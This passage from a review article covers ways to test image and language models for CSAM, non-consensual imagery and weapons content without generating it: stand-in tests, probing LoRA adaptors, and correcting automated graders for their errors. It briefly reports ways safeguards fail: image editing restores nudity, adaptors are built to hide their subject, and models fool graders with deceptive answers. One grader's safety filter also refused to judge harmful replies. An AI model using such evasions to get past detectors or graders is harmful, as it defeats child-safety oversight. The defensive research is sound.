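The method created about 460 nude images, but the researchers had checked that the source pictures did not show a real person. They argue that this carries less risk than using photographs of real people, even with their consent. Their privacy findings support this. At least 81 of the apps sent face data to remote servers, and nine had policies that allowed them to keep it indefinitely, so a volunteer would have had to trust dozens of unfamiliar companies with intimate images. Daffalla and colleagues still want lawmakers to protect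 app-store staff who test with AI-generated nudes, because doubts about the method's legality could discourage them from testing.

These results probably apply well to real victims, because the software performs the same operation whether or not the face belongs to a real person. The main uncertainty is that some apps may detect AI-generated pictures and treat them more strictly or more leniently than photographs. Fictitious faces also cannot test a safeguard that recognises particular people, such as celebrities. A few volunteers could help check both points. The audit did not cover video swaps or apps that remove clothing from a single photograph, so its figures do not describe every tool that people use to make NCII.

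### When the result transfers

A stand-in is most reliable when the system treats it the same way as the prohibited content. The face-swap apps come close to this. A request for a child wearing glasses does not, because no product has a reason to refuse it. A stand-in of this kind can measure what the underlying model can draw, but it cannot test refusal training or filters designed to recognise CSAM, so reporting its success rate as a violation rate would be a mistake.

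Some conclusions also depend less than others on how closely the stand-in resembles the prohibited content. In the glasses experiment, raters could see that the model still drew children despite a filter meant to prevent it, and that finding holds however much glasses differ from nudity. The claim that a person could obtain CSAM from such a model depends on the two being similar, and the figure of 12 prompts depends on that similarity even more. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their analogue. Their images nearly always included a face and showed clothed children, and the law prevented them from checking whether the results carried over to CSAM.

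A stand-in can exaggerate the danger if the real content is harder to produce. The training data in the glasses experiment still contained many people wearing glasses, whereas a developer who removed explicit images as well as children would leave the model with little knowledge of either component of CSAM. The experiment did not test that case. Even the extra filtering might not be enough, because the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images that software had rated as highly explicit, and other researchers still obtained sexual content from the model. Knowledge tests can also exaggerate the danger, as the trial with novices suggests.

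False reassurance is the more serious error. It can arise when the tester chooses a stand-in that is harder for the model to produce than the real content, or when criminals adapt a model using material that researchers cannot lawfully possess. Creţu and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary pictures of children, so their test may underestimate what someone could achieve by training on CSAM itself.

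Component tests can also miss a capability, because people can combine several tools. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that image-editing operations can restore a model's ability to produce nudity after developers thought they had removed it. A tester who examined only the model's response to text prompts would wrongly conclude that the component was missing. Testers should therefore check each component with the editing tools users will have.

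Researchers can partly check a stand-in using only lawful material. They could repeat the glasses experiment with children wearing hats, riding bicycles or standing on their hands. If the filter added about the same effort each time, the choice of glasses would matter less, but if the effort varied widely, the figure for glasses would deserve little trust. More complex combinations may require larger models, since even the unfiltered model has to be able to draw them. According to Koltermann, the study's lead researcher has called for better stand-ins that reflect what adversaries want while keeping the test lawful and ethical.

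Mai and colleagues doubt that tests with lawful material can be conclusive. A model's weights might represent CSAM differently from any stand-in, and criminals might customise models in ways a stand-in cannot imitate. Researchers could then overstate how well a safeguard works or miss an important failure. The same doubt applies to detection tools developed with adaptors trained on adult content instead of CSAM. The proposed remedy is for authorised organisations to repeat the procedures on real material under section 111, once that defence is in operation.

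This seems a sensible use of the power, because a few direct tests could make many lawful ones more useful. An authorised tester could take several models that did well on a stand-in and several that did badly, then test each for the real content, stopping at the first violation. If the models that did badly also produced CSAM more readily, other developers could use the stand-in with more confidence. If not, they would know to stop relying on it. The tester would need to repeat the comparison when developers adopted a new type of model or safeguard, since the relationship might no longer hold.

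If a filtered model still draws children after a dozen prompts, the developer can tell that the filter has failed without generating CSAM. Direct tests are more valuable when a model has passed every lawful test and the developer wants to rely on that result.

Authorisation cannot solve the same problem for biological weapons, because the full test would mean making one. Even in Hong and colleagues' trial, the participants performed stand-in tasks that resembled the dangerous work. Researchers can make such trials larger and more realistic, or recruit people with more laboratory experience, but some uncertainty about the real task will remain.

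## Examining the model's internals instead of its outputs

Results from a lawful stand-in may not carry over to the real content. Testers can avoid this problem by examining a model that someone has built to produce prohibited content, without letting it finish an image. The best-developed methods apply to image models specialised with LoRA adaptors. They infer what the maker trained an adaptor on, either from its weights or from the activity it causes inside the base model.

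Websites that host adaptors have the most obvious use for such a method. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the platform CivitAI reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month. Uploaders' descriptions don't reliably show what these files do. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined 63,288 image adaptors from a large hosting platform and found detailed training records for only about a fifth of them. Uploaders can also falsify or delete these records.

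### The screening task

Suriyakumar's group, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety charity Thorn, set a deliberately narrow task. The tester receives a base model and an adaptor, and must determine whether the adaptor's maker trained it directly on material from a forbidden category such as CSAM. The tester does not see the training images and may not generate any images. To answer, the tester trains a classifier on other adaptors for which the answer is already known.

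The answer therefore depends on what the adaptor was trained on. If someone trained an adaptor on lawful pictures and another person later combined it with other tools to make CSAM, the correct answer would still be 0.

A classifier can also reach the correct answer by recognising the habits of people who make forbidden adaptors. They might favour particular training settings, for example, or use a picture collection with its own style and resolution. The classifier would then fail when a new maker worked differently. Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted a method that responds to the content itself, which a maker cannot change without changing what the adaptor does.

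### Gaussian probing, step by step

The image models in the study refine a compressed numerical version of a picture, called a latent. A separate component, the decoder, turns the finished latent into an image. Gaussian probing uses the refining network and leaves out the decoder:

1. The tester loads the adaptor into its base model.
2. The tester draws an array of random numbers from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The model starts every picture from noise of this kind.
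3. The model runs its usual denoising steps on the array, with no text prompt.
4. At each step, software records the activations at a chosen layer. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.
5. The software averages the activations over all the steps, repeats the process with fresh noise, and averages again.
6. A linear classifier multiplies each of the averaged numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for each class.

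Steps 2 to 5 amount to this formula:

Φ(Δ) = (1/*mT*) Σ *H*(Δ, νⱼ, *t*)

Here Δ is the adaptor's weight changes, νⱼ is the *j*th noise array, *m* is the number of arrays and *T* is the number of denoising steps. *H*(Δ, νⱼ, *t*) is the list of activations recorded at step *t*, and the sum covers every array and every step. The result, Φ(Δ), is a fixed-length list of numbers used as the adaptor's signature. With 512 arrays and 30 steps, each number is the average of 15,360 readings.

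It may seem odd that a model's response to noise would reveal what someone trained it to draw. The argument is that small changes to a network's weights shift its activations roughly in proportion:

*H*(Δ, ν, *t*) − *H*(0, ν, *t*) ≈ *J*Δ

*H*(0, ν, *t*) is the base model's response without the adaptor, and *J* is a matrix of how sensitive each activation is to each weight. An adaptor may contain large changes that barely affect the computation, and multiplying by *J* reduces their influence. Two adaptors trained on similar content should therefore push the activations in similar directions, even if the files look quite different. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the method has to be tested by experiment.

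A tester could probably separate the classes more clearly by searching for the most revealing inputs instead of using random ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the search might find inputs that would generate CSAM, and running it might count as intent to generate CSAM.

No picture appears because the decoder never runs. Suriyakumar also told Zewe that the team never runs the model all the way to the end. This may matter legally, because by the last few steps a decoder could turn the nearly finished latent into a recognisable picture. It is unclear whether the US and British guidance on data convertible into illegal images covers a latent that exists in a computer's memory for a fraction of a second. A cautious tester could stop the run earlier but would lose the later activations.

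### Content, or the habits of the maker

The first experiments used lawful adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and repeated the study on three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed copy of the adaptors' raw weights.

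Both classifiers separated the two classes almost perfectly. The researchers regard this as an upper limit because they had removed most of the complications of a real platform. In a harder test, they ran each classifier on adaptors made from image collections not used in its training. The classifier that used raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and the one that used Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

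To find out what the classifiers were using, the researchers then tested whether each method could tell which of two picture collections an adaptor had been trained on. A method that responds only to content should succeed when one collection is ordinary and the other pornographic, and fail when both are of the same kind. Gaussian probing came close to this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. Classifiers using the raw weights could distinguish almost any two collections, so the weights carried a good deal of information about the source of the pictures. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to use information about both content and source.

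Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the raw weights scored better because the classifier recognised collections. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because recognising familiar collections should not help with one the classifier has never seen. The raw weights may contain both kinds of clue.

The study of real uploads gives better evidence for probing. It used about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI, roughly half of them trained on adult content. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.924, and a classifier that used the raw weights scored 0.920. However, a classifier that used only a crude summary of each file did about as well as the raw-weights classifier, which suggested that the raw-weights classifier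 was detecting differences in how people had trained the adaptors.

The researchers then altered the test adaptors without changing what they would draw. The raw-weight score fell to 0.832, while the Gaussian probing score was 0.943. They tested only one kind of alteration and say that others need study. They also had to infer the adaptors' true classes from descriptions, sample pictures and user reports, so some apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

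Detection also depends on which part of the model is probed. Some adaptors change only the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes of the image network alone missed these adaptors, and adding probes of the text encoder raised the share of adult-content adaptors detected by 28 percentage points.

### The test on CSAM adaptors

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues added adaptors specialised for CSAM, with 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. These adaptors remained with authorised organisations throughout. The other two classes, ordinary and adult, came from around 1,000 CivitAI adaptors. They used 512 noise arrays for each adaptor on the two smaller models but only 4 on FLUX, because of that model's size and the security restrictions on the material.

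Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM adaptors. Classification from the raw weights was much less accurate, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for telling CSAM adaptors from the others, probably because the classifier had a very large number of measurements but very few examples to learn from.

Zewe reports that the method was "100 percent accurate" in identifying models adapted to generate CSAM. This figure is the method's sensitivity, the share of forbidden adaptors that it flagged. Accuracy in the usual sense also counts harmless adaptors that the method flags by mistake, and there were some of those. Even the sensitivity is less certain than 100% suggests. The calculation that limits the violation rate after a clean test run also limits how many adaptors a detector with a perfect record might miss:

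| Base model | CSAM adaptors flagged | Lowest sensitivity consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 of 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method could therefore miss about one forbidden adaptor in seven and still have a 5% chance of catching all 18. The bounds also assume that the adaptors are independent. If one offender made several of them from the same pictures, the classifier may have been trained on some and tested on near-copies of them, which would make the result weaker evidence than it appears.

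The CSAM adaptors also came from a different source than the others, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the source. The checks on picture collections compared only ordinary and adult adaptors. There is some evidence against this explanation. Classifiers using the raw weights had been good at picking up incidental differences, and they would probably have done better here if the source had left an obvious mark. Outsiders cannot check this, because Suriyakumar and colleagues understandably withhold almost everything about where the adaptors came from, since the details could help someone find them. They describe their result as evidence that the classes are separable in these data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

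### False alarms on a large platform

The method flagged a small share of the other adaptors as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues report the highest rates on FLUX, at 4.21% of ordinary adaptors and 1.90% of adult ones. The caption to their chart of errors instead gives under 1% of ordinary adaptors on the two smaller models and 2–4% of adult adaptors overall. Flagging an ordinary adaptor as CSAM is almost certainly a mistake, but flagging an adult one might not be, because the researchers suggest that some makers of adult adaptors may have included CSAM in their training pictures.

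Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when forbidden adaptors are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 uploads, 10 of them specialised for CSAM, and the detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 4.21%, it would produce about 4,200. If 1,000 of the uploads were forbidden, about half the flags would be correct at the 1% rate, but nobody knows how many forbidden adaptors any large platform receives.

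If only 10 uploads are forbidden, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless adaptors for half of its flags to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless adaptors without a false alarm. The platform could instead raise the score required for a flag, but the detector might then miss some forbidden adaptors, and 18 examples are too few to estimate how many.

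A flag also implies that someone may have committed a serious crime, so moderators need to check it without generating the pictures the method is meant to avoid. They can look at the sample pictures, the training record and the person's other uploads, or hold the file back while they investigate. They could also run a second detector. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless adaptors, about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Two detectors trained on similar examples would probably share some mistakes, so more false alarms would remain.

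### Auditing with example pictures

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), which also avoids generating images but requires the tester to have pictures of whatever the adaptor may have learned. This Clemson University group is separate from the OpenAI team that studied safe completions.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to pictures and rewarding the model for predicting the noise. An adaptor trained on pictures of a particular actor should therefore improve the model's predictions for other pictures of that actor. PAIA adds noise to an example picture, asks the model to predict it with and without the adaptor, and compares the errors:

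*d* = ‖ε₁ − ε‖² − ‖ε₀ − ε‖²

ε is the noise that the tester added, ε₁ is the prediction with the adaptor, and ε₀ is the base model's prediction. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The lower *d* is, the more the adaptor has helped with this picture. The tester calculates *d* at many noise levels for a set of unrelated pictures, then checks whether the pictures of the actor stand out from them.

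The predictions also depend on the text prompt, and the tester may not know which words the adaptor's maker used. Prompts have the most influence early in the process, when the picture is mostly noise. For the first half of the process, PAIA therefore restores the base model's weights in the layers that connect text to image. It applies the whole adaptor in the second half, when the prompt matters less.

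The Clemson researchers trained 50 adaptors, each on one celebrity, and PAIA was right 92% of the time when tested on them. The best competing method, which searched for revealing prompts, generated images and classified them, was right 75% of the time. PAIA took about 54 seconds to check for a celebrity once it had processed the unrelated pictures, while the competing method took more than 19 minutes. PAIA's accuracy ranged from 93% to 97% on 690 adaptors from CivitAI, which were trained on celebrities and on characters from cartoons, films and video games. Many of its mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from the same film.

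Most testers could not use PAIA to look for CSAM because they would need to possess CSAM to use as examples. Suriyakumar and colleagues raise this objection, which rules out the method for a hosting platform or a university. The objection is weaker for a police unit that already holds such material lawfully.

PAIA may be much more useful for NCII. Someone who suspects that an adaptor produces intimate images of them could supply ordinary clothed photographs, and the test could estimate, without creating a new image of them, whether the adaptor had learned their likeness. PAIA was correct about 94% of the time on 174 celebrity adaptors from CivitAI, so Mai and colleagues seem too pessimistic about it when they describe the existing non-generative methods as detecting categories of content and not individuals.

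The results of the celebrity test may not hold for most victims, who have far fewer pictures online, and about 1 in 20 of the unrelated pictures in that test produced a false match. A positive result also wouldn't answer the most important question, whether the adaptor was trained on intimate images, because one trained on clothed portraits learns a face just as well.

Investigators sometimes need to know whether someone trained a model on particular illegal pictures. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) examines ways to find out without producing images from the suspect model. Mai and colleagues report that tests for whether a given picture was used in training work better on small models that have fitted their training pictures too closely, as CSAM and NCII adaptors often have. The tests are not yet reliable enough for a prosecution, which would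 need high confidence and very few false matches.

Searching without generating images is harder when the tester doesn't know what an adaptor contains. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) look for the input that most clearly exposes what an adaptor has learned. Their method uses the weights to narrow down the candidates, then renders images to confirm the result. A tester could not render images from a suspected CSAM adaptor. Even narrowing down the candidates might raise the problem of intent that led Suriyakumar and colleagues to use random noise.

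### Reading the weights alone

Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, read the adaptor's file and calculate the direction in which its changes are strongest, without running the image model.

An adaptor changes a layer by adding a matrix, Δ*W*, to the layer's weights. In the simplest case, its effect on an input *x* is:

Δ*Wx* = γ(*a* · *x*)*w*

The vector *a* is a cue, and *a* · *x* measures how strongly the input matches it. The adaptor adds the vector *w* to the layer's output when the cue is present, and γ sets the strength. If someone trained the adaptor to draw a certain child, *a* would help determine when the child appears and *w* how the picture changes. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the direction of *w* from the matrix. In this simple case, the recovered direction does not depend on γ or the cue.

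Real adaptors are messier, so the calculation recovers only the strongest direction in each layer. Africa and colleagues join these directions into one list, called *u*₁, and train a simple classifier on it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the list has 12,480 numbers. An ordinary processor can do all the arithmetic, and the method generates no half-finished latents.

The group tested the method only on lawful adaptors, training 957 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that covered seven subjects such as birds, textures and human faces. The 300 face adaptors used synthetic pictures of children, youths or adults, and stood in for the part of CSAM that involves a child. The researchers also ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the same adaptors. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

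| Task | Weights alone | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Child, youth or adult | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The comparison may slightly understate how well Gaussian probing works, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations at a single layer, and Suriyakumar's group had found that combining layers works better. On the seven subjects, the two methods together scored between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses. One might therefore be useful for checking the other's flags, though nobody has reported testing the combination on CSAM adaptors.

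The weight-only method has a major practical advantage, because a detector's developer can make all the training examples lawfully. Suriyakumar's classifier needs real CSAM adaptors for each base model, which may not be available when a new base model comes out. An age detector needs only adaptors trained on harmless faces, which a laboratory can produce for any new model.

But such a detector looks for adaptors that draw children, and these are usually lawful. Parents make them from family photographs, and illustrators make them for picture books. To find CSAM adaptors, the detector would also have to recognise sexual content and the combination of the two. Africa and colleagues did not test this, and they say their results do not guarantee detection of real CSAM adaptors.

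The age detector correctly gave no confident verdict on any of 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects such as birds and landscapes. This is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate for such adaptors could still be as high as about 0.5%, or nearly 500 in 100,000 uploads. The test also did not include lawful adaptors that do depict children, which the detector is designed to flag.

To test whether the detector responds to the amount of child content, the researchers also trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of child and adult faces. They then applied a detector that had not been trained on mixtures. Its estimate of the probability that an adaptor depicted children rose steadily with the share of child pictures. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

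Another experiment shows that the detector depends partly on the source of the pictures. Two of the collections contained birds. A bird detector trained on one collection and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when trained on both. As Africa and colleagues say, the method had clearly learned something about birds, but the drop shows that it had also learned features specific to the collection it was trained on. All the faces in the age experiment came from a single collection, so its score of 0.993 could fall considerably on adaptors that other people have trained on their own photographs.

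Africa and colleagues found that the signal survived several superficial changes to the files but weakened when they built adaptors designed to hide their subject in ordinary use. For these adaptors, the overall AUROC for age was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. They compare these scores with a chance level of 0.33, but their control experiments confirm that chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is fairly weak. This weakness matters because CSAM law protects everyone under 18. The group also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and has withheld the details.

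### Comparable work on language models

Researchers have found similar traces in language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper by Minder, Dumas and others that Africa and colleagues cite, compares a language model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences reveal the subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. The unrelated text plays much the same role as noise does in Gaussian probing. Other researchers have trained language models to describe how further training has changed them, or have searched an adaptor's weights for signs of hidden behaviour.

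These methods could help a platform notice that someone had trained a language model on, for example, written accounts of child abuse. Some of them produce text, but a short description of the subject a model was trained on is far less dangerous than the content itself.

Non-generative tests are less suited to detecting knowledge about weapons. A language model usually gets its knowledge of chemistry or virology from its original training, and a comparison with the base model cannot reveal what the base model already knew. Knowledge tests measure that better. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore present non-generative tests as a complement in fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where they could reduce how much harmful output people have to read.

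### What remains undone

No published test of this kind can yet show whether a base image model can produce CSAM. Suriyakumar's team hopes to find out whether Gaussian probing can help, according to Zewe. This is much harder than screening adaptors. A classifier needs many labelled examples, and there are thousands of adaptors but only a handful of widely used base models. The label is also harder to define. Adaptors can be labelled by whether they were trained on CSAM, but a base model may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. A developer deciding whether to release a new image model still has to rely on stand-ins or, where the law allows it, on direct tests.

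Testing files individually can also miss what tools can do in combination. In an example from Mai and colleagues, an offender pairs a general image-editing model with an adaptor trained on one person's face, and a detector could correctly clear both files. In principle, a tester could load all the components together and probe the combination, but platforms see files one at a time and cannot know how people will combine them. Africa and colleagues also note that they tested adaptors with a single subject each, while real ones may contain several subjects or may have been trained repeatedly.

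For NCII, the detector would have to establish that an adaptor had learned both a particular person's likeness and how to show that person nude. Mai and colleagues describe research that partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from an adaptor's weights. If the training pictures were intimate, reconstructing them would cause the harm that the test is supposed to avoid. Comparing a reference photograph directly with the weights might be better, but nobody has shown that this works reliably enough for a platform to act on a victim's request.

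## Grading outputs by classifier without people viewing them

Examining a base model's internals cannot yet show whether it will produce prohibited content, so most tests still have to generate outputs. A classifier can grade those outputs so that people don't have to view them, but the results are then only as accurate as the classifier. When violations are rare, a classifier that is right 98% of the time can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags.

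### From generation to deletion

An automated test has five steps:

1. The tester runs the model on an isolated system, with no connection to the internet or to the organisation's ordinary storage and backups.
2. Grading software on the same system labels each output as soon as the model finishes it.
3. The system records the label, the grader's score, the prompt and the model version.
4. Where the law permits, the system sets aside a small random sample for trained reviewers.
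5. The system deletes every other output at once, including temporary copies, and deletes the sample after the review.

The grader has to run inside the isolated system, because sending outputs to another company's model would distribute them. That company might also object. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, reports that submitting harmful requests to commercial models for grading often got accounts suspended.

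The reviewers' sample should include outputs that the grader passed as well as outputs it flagged. In its products, OpenAI has experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier flags it, which limits how much private material people read. In a test, reviewers following the same rule would never see the violations that the grader missed.

Deleted images can't be regraded, so the tester should run every grader they might need before deleting them. If someone later finds a fault in the grader, repeating the test would create more prohibited content. A tester could keep the random seed used to generate each image, since the same model, prompt and seed can usually recreate it. But a prosecutor might then argue that the tester had kept data that can be converted into the image.

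The pipeline does not make an unlawful CSAM test lawful, because creating the image is the offence, however briefly it exists. Automatic deletion could also conflict with US platforms' duty to preserve the CSAM they report. Without legal authorisation, the pipeline suits only content that is lawful to create but dangerous to keep or unpleasant to view, such as most weapons instructions.

### What each grader can miss

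The simplest grader compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash, as Mai and colleagues explain, also matches images that look similar. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), which sets out open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM, notes that developers can obtain hashes from organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children without holding the pictures. But a generated picture is usually new, so it will match nothing on the list even if it shows abuse. Hash matching is mainly useful for detecting when a model has reproduced a picture from its training data or slightly altered one that a user uploaded.

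Image classifiers can recognise new pictures, but each looks for something different. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes three common ones:

- NudeNet looks for exposed body parts.
- The Stable Diffusion safety filter converts a picture into numbers and checks how close they are to any of 17 sensitive concepts.
- Q16 judges whether a picture is generally appropriate.

NudeNet could therefore pass a picture of a clothed person being tortured, and the Stable Diffusion filter could pass anything far enough from its 17 concepts. To recognise CSAM, a classifier must assess age as well as sexual content, and the training-data filters discussed earlier often missed children. Thorn sells a classifier built to detect suspected new CSAM in a model's training data, inputs and outputs. No image classifier can recognise NCII from the picture alone, because the picture doesn't show whether the person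 consented.

A text safety classifier is usually a fairly small language model trained on labelled examples to mark text as safe or unsafe. It is fast and can run on the tester's own computers, but it may respond to a reply's topic or tone and miss what the reply reveals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. This is a serious weakness because newer models often apologise before offering a safe alternative.

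A general-purpose language model can instead grade replies using a written rubric, a list of questions or standards for judging a reply. The tester can change the rubric without retraining the grader and can include the original request, which a grader often needs to recognise a safe completion. However, the grader may itself have been trained to avoid harmful subjects. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, one grader's safety filter blocked it from judging bad replies more often than others. Dropping those cases would remove violations from the results.

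### Scoring how much a dangerous answer would help

Suppose a model answers a request for chemical weapon instructions with a confident procedure in which every step is wrong. The model has complied, but nobody could use the answer. A rubric for weapons content therefore needs to measure useful detail as well as compliance.

HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published in 2024, provided a shared set of harmful requests and a trained classifier that marked each reply as harmful or not. StrongREJECT, from the same year, used a rubric that scored refusals zero and rated other replies on how specific and convincing they were. This stopped vague replies from earning high scores, but a specific and convincing reply can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites later research that found many apparently successful attacks had produced invented or useless instructions, and a study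 in which models fooled the graders with deceptive answers that sounded harmful.

A better rubric for weapons starts with a subject expert's list of the details someone would need. The grader gives a reply credit only for the listed details it states correctly. The invented example below lists 10 details and counts a reply as a violation if it gets at least four right.

| Reply | Did the model comply? | Correct details | Violation? |
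|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal followed by general safety advice | No | 0 | No |
| Confident procedure with every step wrong | Yes | 0 | No |
| Vague overview | Partly | 2 | No |
| Accurate procedure surrounded by warnings | Yes | 7 | Yes |

The tester should still report how often the model complied. Even a wrong procedure shows that the refusal training failed, and a more capable model with the same weakness might give a correct one. The tester should also set the threshold before the test, because raising it from four details to eight would make the last reply acceptable.

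Counting correct details is a rough measure of danger, because seven may be useless without an eighth, and an experienced chemist could be missing only one. Experts can give essential steps more weight and give no credit for facts found in any school textbook, so that a long but elementary answer isn't scored as dangerous.

The list of correct answers makes grading easier, since a language model can compare a reply with it without knowing the chemistry. But the list also summarizes the dangerous information, so the tester must guard it as carefully as the outputs, and keep it after deleting them.

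### Correcting the violation rate for grader error

A grader makes two kinds of error, so the tester needs two figures to describe it. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If *v* is the true violation rate, then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*)

The first product is the violations that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *v* gives the correction:

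*v* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It works for any imperfect test, including a medical one.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of outputs. The estimated violation rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01/0.88, which is about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the grader would flag 300. About 102 of those would be real violations and 198 would be false alarms, and the grader would miss about 11 other violations.

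If the specificity were 0.97, the estimate would be zero, because the grader would flag about 3% of outputs even if the model never produced a violation. At 0.96, the formula would give a negative rate, which usually means the tester has misjudged the grader or chance has affected the results. Testers normally report a negative estimate as zero, but this does not prove that the model is safe.

A difference of one percentage point in specificity is hard to measure. If people label 200 outputs as acceptable and the grader passes 196 of them, its estimated specificity is 0.98, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.99. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point on either side would take about 3,000 such outputs.

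*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader as well as uncertainty from the test. Suppose the 3% came from 10,000 outputs, and people had measured specificity on 1,000 acceptable outputs and sensitivity on 100 violations. The interval for the true violation rate would run from 0% to about 2.1%. Testing another 10,000 outputs would barely narrow it, because almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

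When violations are rare, people should therefore spend most of their labelling time on acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds. Labelling mostly acceptable outputs is convenient for testers of prohibited content because those are the outputs that people can lawfully and safely view.

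Uncorrected figures usually make a fairly safe model look worse than it is. With the example grader, the flagged rate overstates the violation rate when the true rate is below about 17%. Above that, the flagged rate is too low because missed violations outnumber false alarms.

Even when a run has no flags, the tester should divide the upper bound of about 3/*n* by the grader's sensitivity. After 3,000 attempts with no flags, the bound is 0.1% for a perfect grader, 0.11% for one that catches 90% of violations, and 0.2% for one that catches half.

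### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a grader's errors. People label a small random sample of the outputs, the grader labels that sample and a much larger set, and the tester uses the grader's labels to make the human estimate more precise. In the form that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses, the calculation is:

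estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in the large set − machine rate in the sample)

The weight λ determines how much the machine labels count. At zero, the tester uses only the human labels.

Suppose reviewers label 500 outputs and find six violations, a rate of 1.2%. The grader flags 3.2% of the same outputs but 3.0% of another 10,000, so the labeled sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious material than usual. If λ is one-third, the estimate is 1.2% + ⅓ × (3.0% − 3.2%), or about 1.1%.

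The grader's bias affects both machine rates equally, so it cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this makes the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ. The sample must be representative, so the calculation would fail if reviewers looked only at flagged outputs.

The benefit can be modest. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) measured the quality of product search results. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human labels reduced the standard error, a measure of typical sampling error, from 4.45 to 3.50. About 18 more human labels would have achieved the same reduction.

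When violations are rare, the tester has to choose λ carefully. With the grader from the earlier example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), a λ of 1 would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, because so many of the grader's flags are false alarms. The best value, about one-third, would reduce the variance by roughly 30%, equivalent to adding about 43% more human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that adding poor machine labels can do harm. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that with very few human labels, the method sometimes did worse than using those labels alone. A sample of 500 counts as small here if only five or six of its outputs are violations.

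The method also needs people to label outputs from the model under test. Developers can do this for weapons instructions, but they cannot do it for CSAM without authorisation.

### How often graders disagree with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that automated graders performed little better than chance on replies to adversarial requests. The study used 100 HarmBench requests, four downloadable language models and five ways of making the requests, including asking directly. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four automated graders with the human ratings on 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless.

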